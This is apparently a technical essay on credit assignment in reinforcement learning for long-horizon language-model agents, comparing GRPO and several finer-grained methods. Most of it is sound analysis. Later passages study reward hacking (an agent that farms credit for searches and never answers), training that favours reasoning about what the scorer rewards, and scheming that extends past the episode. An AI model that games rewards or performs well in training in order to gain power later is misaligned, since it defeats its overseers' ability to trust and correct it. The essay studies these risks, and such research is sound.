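A developer who scores only the finished work gives the training algorithm one number per attempt, and the algorithm has to turn that number into an update for every decision the agent made. A widely used method for language models does this in the simplest possible way. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the rule as

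$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts at the same task.

Suppose a coding agent tries a repair 8 times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of a successful attempt gets a credit of +1.73 and every token of a failed one gets −0.58. If a successful agent spent turns 3 to 9 chasing a wrong theory, those turns still get +1.73, and if a failing agent found the fault at once but later broke something else, finding the fault still gets −0.58. Some descriptions of GRPO, including Zhang's, leave out the division by $\sigma$, which would change the credits to +0.75 and −0.25 but leave their signs the same.

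Versions of the method also differ in how they treat attempts of unequal length. Tan and colleagues average over the steps of each attempt first, so a long attempt counts as much as a short one. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens in the group, so a success of 60 turns has about six times the weight of a success of 10 turns. Attempts in which the agent runs into trouble and recovers are usually longer than those without trouble, so averaging over tokens gives recoveries more weight in training. It also gives more weight to long failures.

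In long tasks, a single score covers many tokens: about 23,000 in the hard mathematics solution described earlier and about 131,000 in the 64-turn software repair. For agents that operate a desktop computer, Zhang gives 50 to 100 turns and up to a million tokens. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens share it. Zhang estimates that, with 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. He makes a safer claim elsewhere in the survey, that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

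### What equal credit reinforces

Equal credit still works to some extent, because a large number of attempts sorts useful habits from useless ones. Under the basic policy-gradient rule, with the same credit for every action, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, S), \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$S$ is the direction that would make everything the agent did in that attempt more likely. Its average over the agent's own attempts is zero, since raising the probability of some actions means lowering that of others. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, and that update is the covariance between $S$ and the reward.

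For a single habit the formula becomes very simple. Say that an agent shows the habit with probability $p$ when the occasion arises, once per attempt, and succeeds with probability $q_1$ if it does and $q_0$ if it doesn't. The expected push on the habit, measured in log-odds with a learning rate of 1, is

$$p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

If an agent tries again after a failed repair 20% of the time, and succeeds 40% of the time when it does and never when it doesn't, the push is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.064$. A habit that makes no difference, such as opening each message with a cheerful remark, gets an expected push of zero. (GRPO's own group statistics change the size of these pushes, but not their sign.)

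In practice, training works with limited samples. For example, a habit that appears in half of all attempts and raises success from 20% to 30% gets an expected push of 0.025 per attempt, but the random part of the push varies by about 0.22 from one attempt to the next. The accumulated push takes about 300 attempts, or nearly 40 groups of eight, to reach twice the accumulated noise. The cheerful remark is subject to the same noise, so over a short run of training it can gain as much as the useful habit.

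A disposition that affects decisions throughout an attempt has an advantage here, because each of those decisions adds to the training update that reinforces it. Suppose an agent retries after each setback with probability 0.7, always gets past the setback if it retries, and fails the task if it gives up once.

| Setbacks per attempt | Success rate | Expected push on trying again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.21 |
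| 3 | 34% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.08 |

When the task has three setbacks, every successful attempt contains three retries, and all three get credit. With ten setbacks, each success contains ten retries, but successes are so rare that training reinforces retrying less than it does with one setback.

The update can favour retrying even if attempts with many retries usually fail, because it compares trying again with giving up at the same point. Suppose that after a setback the agent has a 20% chance of success if it tries again and none if it gives up, while the group as a whole succeeds 25% of the time. Before the division by $\sigma$, trying again gets −0.05 on average and giving up gets −0.25. Both values are negative, but the value for giving up is lower, and since the probabilities of the two choices add up to one, trying again becomes more likely. Tan and colleagues criticise GRPO for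 using a baseline from the start of the task at every later step. In this example the outdated baseline adds noise but doesn't reverse the expected update.

Giving every decision in an attempt equal credit should strengthen persistent steering wherever steering raises the success rate, along with some habits that merely happened to occur in successful attempts. Habits also share weights inside the network, so strengthening one may strengthen others that had no effect on the result. This is an inference from the update rule, and there is little evidence for it. A direct test would measure how strongly each of many habits correlates with success in one round of training and check whether that predicts which habits strengthen in the next.

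Zhang describes RAGEN, a framework for training agents, whose developers found that agents trained with equal credit fell into an "echo trap". The agents converged on repeating themselves, for instance by calling the same tool with the same parameters. This looks like persistence but isn't persistent steering. Zhang thinks the signal was too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones, though he treats this as one study's evidence of a failure mode and not as a general law. If he is right, equal credit on long tasks may strengthen the tendency to repeat an action before it strengthens the tendency to try a different one.

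### Credit in hindsight

Tan and colleagues try to work out which steps mattered by looking back from the result. Their method, HCAPO, rests on an idea from earlier reinforcement learning. If learning that an attempt succeeded makes one of its actions seem more likely than it did beforehand, the action probably helped. The ratio of the two probabilities scales the credit:

$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, s_{\text{final}})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

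The denominator is the policy's ordinary probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the numerator is the probability of the same action given that the attempt ended in the successful state $s_{\text{final}}$. If the agent installs a library 20% of the time in general but 60% of the time in attempts that succeed, the ratio for installing it is 3.

To estimate the numerator, the training software puts the successful final state into the model's prompt and has the model score the action it already took. This hindsight scoring takes about 8.3% of training time, because the model doesn't write any new text. Tan and colleagues consider the denominator too hard to compute, so they replace it with the average hindsight score over all the actions in the attempt. They then add the scaled credit to the usual GRPO credit.

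This replacement can hinder learning to recover from mistakes, because it favours predictable actions over surprising ones even when the surprising one contributed more to success. Suppose a routine command has a probability of 0.9 both before and after the result is known, while an unusual fix has a probability of 0.1 beforehand and 0.3 in hindsight. The true ratios of hindsight to prior probability are 1 and 3. If the average hindsight score in the attempt is 0.6, HCAPO instead gives the routine command 1.5 and the fix 0.5, before any sharpening or clipping of the scores. A partial safeguard cancels negative hindsight credit in successful attempts, so the fix would still get its ordinary +1.73.

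HCAPO also can't identify the good moves in a failed attempt. It multiplies the reward by the ratio, and the reward for a failure is 0, so every move gets a hindsight value of 0, however useful it was.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps starting from the same situation, had reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so most of the gain over GRPO was possible without hindsight. Agents trained with HCAPO finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, versus about 7.8 with GRPO. Tan and colleagues report that the share of redundant actions fell during training, but they define an action as redundant if it has a low hindsight score, and training rewards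 high hindsight scores.

### Comparing moves from the same situation

GiGPO finds steps in different attempts at which the agent saw the same thing, and compares how well each attempt did from there. This is more precise than comparing whole attempts, but only a few of the eight attempts may have passed through a given situation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which adjusts the weight given to this step-level comparison at each step.

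The software gives the local comparison more weight when a response is more surprising. It measures how improbable each response was per token and divides by the average for the attempt to get a score $c_t$. The weight on the local comparison is $0.5 + 0.25c_t$, capped at 1, and the credit for the whole attempt gets the rest. A response of average surprise puts 75% of the weight on the local comparison, and one at least twice as surprising puts all of it there. The reasoning is that an improbable response often marks a point where the agent could have acted differently and the choice mattered, though it may only reflect unusual wording.

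The researchers ran a useful set of controls with a 1.5-billion-weight model on ALFWorld:

| How the training combined the two kinds of credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Credit for the whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Local comparison only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| Mixture adjusted at each step by surprise | 96.9% |
| The same scores, shuffled among the steps of each attempt | 88.5% |

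The shuffled version used the same set of scores in each attempt but assigned them to the wrong steps, which lowered the result by 8 points. The placement of credit therefore matters, as well as the amount of each kind. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained one model of each size with GACA and, for this test, reported the best result from evaluations made every 5 updates. At the last update, the model scored 96.1%.

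Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, return to hindsight but avoid asking the model for it. They use Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an action given success to the probability of success given the action. If each action leads to one definite next situation, and the chance of success depends only on the current situation, the hindsight ratio becomes

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s')}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

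where $s'$ is the situation after action $a$. A move that takes the agent from a 40% chance of success to an 80% chance has a ratio of 2. The credit for a step is the logarithm of this ratio, which is a difference of potentials of the kind described in the last section, with the logarithm of the success chance as the potential.

GraphHCA estimates the chances by merging all the attempts in a group into one map of situations and moves, then working backward from the known results. Every attempt that passed through a situation adds to the estimate of how promising it is. The algorithm then compares the credits of all moves made from the same situation and adds the result of that comparison to the GRPO credit.

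The missing library shows the difference this makes. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts succeed and 4 of the 8 run into the missing library. Two agents install it and reach the same situation, from which one succeeds and the other fails for an unrelated reason. The other two rewrite the program to avoid the library, and both fail. These are the credits for each agent's move at the error.

| Move at the error | GRPO | GACA | GraphHCA |
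|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the library, later succeeds | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Installs the library, later fails | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| Rewrites the program, fails | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

GACA gives the same result as GRPO here whatever the weights. Its local comparison still scores each move by the outcome of that one attempt, and one in four of the attempts at the error succeeds, the same rate as in the whole group. GraphHCA scores a move by the situation it led to, so the agent that installed the library gets positive credit for doing so even though it failed later.

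Two features of GraphHCA limit this effect. First, it discounts success by 5% for each further step to discourage detours, so a recovery with a 60% chance of success that takes ten extra steps ranks no higher than a quick patch with a 36% chance. Second, if only one attempt reached a situation, the step it took there gets no extra credit. In a household simulator, eight attempts often meet in the same room with the same objects. In a 64-turn software repair, agents write different code and read different output, so exact matches would become rare after the first few turns and the method would behave more like GRPO.

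The gains are large in small environments. With a 7-billion-weight model, the three methods report these success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GACA | 77.6% | 98.2% | 66.1% | 83.6% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |

The GRPO columns should agree, but they differ by more than 9 points on WebShop. Zhu and colleagues' GRPO agent did better than HCAPO. Comparisons between papers are therefore worth little, and even HCAPO's gain on WebShop could depend on how well tuned the baseline was.

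In a cleaner comparison within their own setup, Zhu and colleagues judged each situation by the best route any attempt had found from it instead of by the average result, and success with the 1.5-billion-weight model fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. Their method's lead over rival methods was largest on the two kinds of chore that need the most steps. This fits the view that precise credit matters more as tasks get longer, though the chores still have a limit of 50 steps.

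### Credit from the model's own citations

The Self-Credit method of Yin and colleagues deals with longer searches, in which the agent's record outgrows what the model can read at once. The agent then replaces the record with a summary, and training requires the summary to cite the earlier turns that held important evidence. The cited turns become candidates for extra credit.

A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the algorithm checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. It treats two searches as the same move if they returned mostly the same documents. If at least two successful attempts cite a move and no failed one does, the move gets more credit. If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the extra credit disappears. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, the penalty grows. This is close to the covariance account, but the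 algorithm measures the association explicitly within each group instead of letting it emerge over hundreds of attempts. Because the algorithm only multiplies the credit of the whole attempt by a positive number, a good move in a failed attempt still gets a negative update.

Yin and colleagues trained on 747 difficult search questions from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and tested on another 83. One of their baselines, SUPO, also summarises its record but gives every token equal credit, so it helps separate the effect of how credit is assigned from the effect of summarising. The table gives accuracy and average number of turns for two model sizes.

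| Training | 8 billion weights | Turns | 32 billion weights | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 10.8 | 33.3% | 13.2 |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 6.7 | 38.2% | 10.9 |
| SUPO | 32.1% | 13.4 | 36.9% | 40.8 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 37.9 | 47.0% | 39.4 |

With the smaller model, Self-Credit agents searched for almost three times as long as SUPO agents and answered more questions. With the larger model, they searched for about as long as SUPO agents and still answered more. The test set is small, so Self-Credit's 8.5-point lead over the next-best method with the smaller model amounts to seven questions.

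Yin and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one component at a time. Without the extra penalty for moves repeatedly cited in failed attempts, the smaller model learned to search excessively and never commit to an answer, and its accuracy fell to 26.5%. The researchers suspect that it was pursuing the credit for citable searches. Credit for individual steps can therefore produce an agent that keeps working without finishing its task, like the bicycle rider that circled to collect its bonus.

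Finer credit assignment can also give worse results than equal credit. On GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, a model trained with GiGPO scored 13.3%, compared with 34.3% for GRPO and 39.2% for Self-Credit. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the smaller GiGPO model opened no documents containing the required evidence.

### When the log cannot settle who deserves credit

All of these methods judge moves from a record of what happened, but Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and results may not be enough to tell whether a move helped or hurt.

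His construction is short, and an example makes it concrete. Before running the tests, an agent either clears a cache or leaves it alone. Half the time the cache is stale, and the log doesn't show which. The agent happens to clear the cache exactly when it is stale, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds would produce this log:

- Clearing the cache always works, and leaving it alone fails when it is stale. Clearing then raises the success rate by half.
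- Leaving the cache alone always works, and clearing it fails when it is fresh. Clearing then lowers the success rate by half.

The log is identical in both worlds because it contains no case where the agent clears a fresh cache or leaves a stale one. A method that uses only the log therefore can't determine even the sign of the credit, and more logs of the same kind don't help.

Zhang also proves that a trainer can measure the credit by restoring the exact state before the move, running both alternatives from there in the same way, and comparing the average results. Giving the model the same text again isn't enough if files, web pages or databases have changed since. If the agent has sent an email or called an outside service, it may be impossible to restore the state.

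The problem arises because the agent's choice depended on something missing from the record. GRPO mostly avoids it because the software samples each action from probabilities that depend only on what the model has seen. Over enough attempts, hidden facts balance out across actions, so the credit is noisy but correct on average. The finer methods reduce the noise but can reintroduce the error. GiGPO and GACA match steps by what the agent currently sees, but those steps may have different histories that influenced both the action and the result. For example, an agent that reruns the tests after twenty turns of careful repair is in a better position than one that reruns them without that work, even if both see the same error message. A local comparison could then credit the rerun for the repair. HCAPO avoids this kind of matching, but it relies on the model's estimate of what a successful agent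 would have done.

A trainer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between many attempts with crude credit and fewer with precise credit. Zhang reports that nobody has systematically worked out which is better, but he conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as tasks grow longer. He notes that researchers had tested methods of this kind on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while agents doing software repair routinely take 50 to 100 or more. Self-Credit's 38 or 39 turns are slightly above the tested range.

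### Does finer credit strengthen recovery?

Finer credit could considerably strengthen the moves that get an agent past a setback. Equal credit gives a mistake and the recovery from it the same update, so training needs many attempts to separate them. GraphHCA can separate them within one group, and in the example above it rewarded installing the missing library even in an attempt that failed later. On tasks where most attempts fail, many good recoveries probably occur in failed attempts, where equal credit discourages them.

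But several of these methods are also biased against recovery. HCAPO's estimate favours predictable moves, and the right response to a rare setback may be an unusual one. GraphHCA's discount penalises long repairs. Recovery often begins with a search for information, such as reading a log file that turns out to contain nothing useful. Zhang points out that most current methods score an action by its result, not by whether it was sensible given what the agent knew, so a reasonable check that finds nothing can lose credit.

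Finer credit may also reduce the need to recover, because if training can separate a mistake from the recovery that follows, it discourages the mistake as well as strengthening the recovery. For example, if the setback rate on a 100-step task falls from 2% to 0.5% per step, the average number of setbacks per attempt falls from 2 to 0.5, so training has a quarter as many chances to strengthen recovery. The shorter WebShop attempts under HCAPO could mean that its agents made fewer mistakes, recovered faster or explored less, and Tan and colleagues' figures don't distinguish between these.

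All four papers mainly report success rates, and none gives the share of setbacks that agents overcame. The effect of credit assignment on selection for recovery is therefore unknown, and the mechanisms could either strengthen or weaken it. Zhang's survey lists a method, PivoARL, that would favour recovery by design, because it looks for a decisive retry and assigns credit around it. To test the other methods, a trainer could insert errors, as Zhao suggests for measuring recovery, and compare how often agents get past them after training with equal credit and with finer credit. The comparison should hold the overall success rate equal, because an agent that is better at everything will also recover more often.

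## How success rates limit the strength of selection

Training works by comparing successes with failures, so it needs some of each, however the trainer spreads credit. On a very long task nearly every attempt fails, which leaves little to compare. A longer task can therefore select for recovery more weakly than a shorter one, even though recovery matters more to the result of the longer task.

Suppose that in each attempt an agent recovers from setbacks with probability $q$, at the rates assumed earlier, and otherwise gives up at the first one. By the last section's formula for the push on a single habit, the average push on recovery is

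$$q(1-q)\,\bigl(P_{\text{recovers}} - P_{\text{never recovers}}\bigr)$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is small when the agent almost never or almost always recovers. The gap in brackets depends on task length. The table uses the earlier illustrative rates, a setback on 2% of steps and recovery from 90% of setbacks, for an agent with $q = 0.2$.

| Steps | Gap in success rates | Ratio of success rates | Push on recovery | Overall success |
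|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.026 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 0.110 | 27% |
| 500 | 0.37 | about 9,000 | 0.059 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | about 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.003 | 0.4% |

The gap peaks near 127 steps and then shrinks, while the ratio keeps growing. At 2,000 steps, the agent recovered in almost every successful attempt, so recovery correctly gets the credit. But the agent succeeds only about once in 270 attempts, so the push toward recovering is weaker than on a ten-step task.

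The best episode length also depends on how often the agent already tries to recover from setbacks. If it makes this choice independently at each setback, selection for trying is strongest at about 60 steps when it tries 20% of the time, at 90 steps when it tries half the time, and at about 340 steps when it tries 95% of the time.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is

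$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) calls a group of attempts informative if it contains both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups are informative at a success rate of $p = 0.5$. An agent that always tries to recover succeeds on 1.8% of the 2,000-step tasks above, and at that rate only 14% of groups are informative. For the agent that tries to recover in a fifth of its attempts, under 3% are.

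Uninformative groups are common even on short tasks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which a small Meta model had attempted 64 times. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update, and with groups of 64, 17% would give none. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, measured two small models during training and found that 46% and 53% of groups were informative on mathematics, and 37% and 43% on logic puzzles.

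Once a single attempt succeeds, GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores much of the update. Bay and Yearick prove that, when $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the update equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the successful attempts and the average direction that favours the failed ones. One success in eight gives a multiplier of 0.33, two thirds of the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of this, 0.11 against a maximum of 0.25. In a simulation of 6,000 problems, with one adjustable number per problem in place of a language model, the hardest quarter reached an average solve rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

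Dividing by the group's standard deviation has no effect on a group with no successes. When successes are rare, it makes the average multiplier about three times as large for groups of eight, but that average still falls in proportion to $p$. The update then also depends on what happened in a single attempt, and a lucky success gets the same +2.65 credit as a well-judged recovery.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring each attempt against a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so that failed attempts get a negative score even when the whole group fails. It proves that, on average, the updates from all-failed groups raise the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. But if failures score −1, the average update from these groups is a fraction of the ordinary gradient. The ordinary gradient is tiny for recovery at 2,000 steps, so it would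 take a great many failures to distinguish this update from noise.

### Finding the first success

A trainer can't reinforce a success that never happens. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices works. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average to succeed once. Until then, a reward given only at the end doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer. Ten more steps make the search about a thousand times longer.

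A pretrained model that makes the right choice 90% of the time completes the 20 steps in 12% of attempts, so a group of eight will usually include a success. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts pretrained models with earlier game-playing systems, which had to learn everything from reward and could get stuck producing bad experience and learning from it. The essay argues that pretraining gives language models such a wide range of behaviour that reinforcement learning on them hardly has to explore yet.

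The initial advantage shrinks as tasks lengthen. If a task requires 200 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 13% of attempts.

The model must also sometimes produce the behaviour the trainer hopes to select. *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, raises this concern about general problem-solving. A policy of thinking through the best approach may hardly ever appear among a model's attempts. A simple rule of thumb appears more often, earns reward and spreads, which makes the general approach even rarer. The same could happen to recovery. If recovering raises the success rate by the same amount in both cases, an agent that recovers in 1% of its attempts is pushed towards recovery about a sixteenth as strongly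 as one that recovers in 20%.

### Keeping tasks within reach

Developers can raise the starting success rate with demonstrations. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the desired behaviour. Ordinary internet text contains too few examples of agents at work, so mid-training has to get the model to succeed on some attempts. If the demonstrations include recoveries, they also raise $q$ by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. The finished agent's persistence then comes partly from imitation, and its behaviour alone doesn't show how much came from reward.

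Another approach is to choose tasks of middling difficulty. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, which compares the update's average size with its random variation. When the success rate $p$ is below 25% or above 75%, the ratio is less than $4N\,p(1-p)$, where $N$ is the number of attempts. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1.8%, the bound is 0.57, so the noise outweighs the signal. In a sample of mathematics problems, one small model failed all 50 attempts at 34% of the problems, and another did so at 26%.

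Their method makes four to eight attempts at each problem, then makes the rest of the group's attempts only if some of the first ones succeed and others fail. They report that training reached the same accuracy two to six times faster. However, the preprint carries a September 2025 notice that an issue is under investigation and the results may change.

*Actor-Curator* (2026) calculates that the average size of GRPO's normalised credit is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which also peaks at a 50% success rate. At a 1.8% success rate, it is 27% of its maximum, whereas $p(1-p)$ is only 7% of its maximum. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes hard tasks more useful but does not change the best difficulty.

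Finding out which tasks are useful takes more computation for agents. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) notes that, without further assumptions, the only way to learn whether a task gives a useful signal is to run it. Its method assumes that similar tasks are about equally useful. *GenEnv* (2025) instead trains a simulator to generate tasks on which the agent's success rate is close to a target, and *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) adds harder problems in stages, once earlier training has raised the model's success on them.

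A task's current success rate doesn't show whether it will stay useful for training. Ellison and colleagues compare a problem that moves from 5% to 20% success with one that moves from 55% to 92%. The second gains more accuracy, but nearly all its attempts will soon succeed, and its groups will then stop providing a training signal. They therefore trained a model briefly on 512 problems, measured its success on every problem before and after, and favoured problems that had risen from near zero without approaching 100%. In the main training run on mathematics, this raised the share of informative groups from 46% to 61% for the smaller model, and its accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The preparation took about 15% as many attempts as the main run.

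Easier versions of a long task serve the same purpose. A trainer can start the agent 100 steps from the end of a 2,000-step task, where an agent that recovers succeeds 82% of the time, and move the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

Suppose a developer always chooses the length at which an agent that recovers succeeds half the time. The success formulas then give a gap of about

$$\frac{1}{2} - 2^{-1/(1-r)}$$

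where $r$ is the share of setbacks from which it recovers. The gap is 0.25 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.499 for $r = 0.9$. The setback rate and the number of steps have dropped out. If tasks lengthen only as fast as the agent improves, the absolute signal stays near 0.5 at any length, so longer tasks weaken selection only when they outrun the agent's ability.

### Information per unit of computing

Even with a good curriculum, long attempts use a lot of compute for the information they provide. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can provide. Each token in pretraining provides at most about 16 bits, and perhaps 3 for most of the process. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt. Ord guesses that a task near the limit of what 2025 models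 could do took about a million output tokens, so the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens, around a millionth of the rate in pretraining.

A pass/fail score provides a full bit of information only at a 50% success rate. At 1.8%, an attempt yields about 0.13 bits on average, so a task that is too long uses more tokens per score and provides less information in each score.

The recovery example shows a similar disadvantage for long tasks. If every attempt runs to its full length, 1,000 steps of experience cover a hundred attempts at a ten-step task but only half an attempt at a 2,000-step task. The gap in success rates multiplied by the number of attempts is 16 at ten steps, 6.9 at 100, 0.7 at 500 and 0.009 at 2,000, so shorter tasks are always better per unit of computing in this model. A developer who wanted only to teach recovery would choose short tasks full of setbacks,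 though some setbacks, such as a mistake that surfaces hours later, can only occur on long tasks.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark charts for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning brings the same gain as 100 times more compute when the model answers. Ord suggested that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cited this estimate and complained that people were using the prestige of pretraining, which had followed a clean trend for years, to justify optimism about training on verifiable rewards, which had no well-fitted public trend. He also thought that developers' spending on practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser, implied that they didn't expect their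 models to learn on the job soon.

A forum commenter replying to Ord under *how well does rl scale* pointed out a gap in the argument. If reinforcement learning were 10,000 times less efficient throughout, its progress curve would shift but keep the same slope. A shallower slope requires efficiency to get worse during training, which longer episodes could cause. Ord agreed that his theory did not have quite the right form to explain the data. As an example, he noted that DeepSeek-R1's answers grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total computing grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computing yields only ten times the updates.

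That would explain part of the poor scaling. The commenter guessed that, to match a gain from pretraining, reinforcement learning needs the pretraining compute multiplier raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, compared with Ord's 3. A gain that takes 100 times more pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, instead of a million times more. He added that trainers could reduce the problem by controlling episode length.

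Other replies questioned whether the number of bits learned is a good guide to capability. One pointed out that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was far more capable than its predecessor GPT-4o, although reinforcement learning had supplied only a minute share of the information in its weights. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers an explanation that it labels speculative. Most bits in pretraining concern the exact wording of text, while the single bit from an attempt concerns success at the task. Models sometimes improve strongly within ten updates. Training them to imitate their own successful attempts works less well, although it uses a signal from every token. The essay accepts that reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds fairly often, and that it can move the model only a short distance from its starting point.

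Even weak selection may be enough to make a model more persistent. A model that already knows how to fix a missing library needs only to try more often, and every task with a setback gives evidence for the same change. Learning an unfamiliar database system from pass-or-fail scores would take far more information. Ord's limit therefore seems to constrain the learning of new skills more than the strengthening of a general habit. He similarly concludes that reinforcement learning improves models a lot in the areas developers train and less in others.

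### Long horizons without exploration

Training can fail for reasons other than low success rates. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) removed the exploration problem by training agents on fixed recordings of simulated robots, with up to a billion recorded steps per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The tasks included moving eight cubes and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the cubes. Performance often stopped improving as the data grew, and enlarging the network to 591 million weights did not fix this.

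To find out why, the researchers built a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions and two possible actions at each. The correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Random exploration would almost never reach the end of a long lock, but the agents learned from recordings that covered every position evenly. One method learned each position's value from its own estimate for the next position, and another used its estimate for the position 64 steps ahead. The one-step method got much worse as the lock grew, because small errors accumulated from one estimate to the next. The 64-step method did much better because it went through far fewer estimates.

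On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues shortened the horizon in two ways. They updated values over several steps at once, and they split the agent into one part that chooses an intermediate goal and another that tries to reach it. Only one method, which did both, made real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four.

GRPO doesn't build one estimate on another, so this failure doesn't apply to it. It could affect process reward models that learn by temporal differences, because they build estimates this way. The split agent as a whole can still steer persistently, because its upper part can choose a new intermediate goal whenever something goes wrong.

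### Reward-seeking and the number of environments

The formula for recovery can also describe competition between motives. The behavioral selection model described earlier leaves open how quickly training strengthens one motive over another. Suppose that in a fraction $z$ of attempts the agent reasons about what the scorer will reward, and succeeds at rate $s$. In the rest it relies on habits suited to that environment and succeeds at rate $l$. The push on reward-seeking is then

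$$z(1-z)(s-l)$$

Reward-seeking becomes more common only while $s$ is greater than $l$, and practice also improves the habits. If $z$ starts very small, the habits may catch up before reward-seeking has become common.

Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking over habits. If reasoning about reward transfers between environments while habits do not, then with $N$ environments reward-seeking is reinforced $N$ times as often as each habit. When $z$ starts small, reward-seeking takes over if $N$ times the starting value of $z$ exceeds a threshold set by the initial success rates and learning speeds. If 50 environments are just enough when the starting model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, about 500 are needed when it does so in 0.1%. If habits transfer equally well, adding environments gives reward-seeking no advantage.

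This toy model makes strong assumptions. It sorts every attempt into one of two types, assumes that reasoning about reward helps at first, and treats the two skills as separate, although a reward-seeking agent would also use its coding habits. Researchers could test it on small language models, where they can measure the starting rates and transfer.

If both kinds of attempt almost always fail in an environment, the gap is near zero and the environment adds almost nothing to the effective $N$. Christiano's view that varied training produces a general pursuit of reward should therefore be limited to training on varied tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

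## Whether steering extends past the end of the episode

An agent that persistently pursues a goal for an hour and then stops is less worrying than one that still pursues it a year later. Scheming, in which an AI performs well in training so that it can gain power later, requires a goal that extends past the end of the episode. The risk argument therefore depends on whether an agent that learns to steer until its score arrives will also steer toward outcomes after that, and on whether longer episodes make this more likely.

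### Where an episode ends

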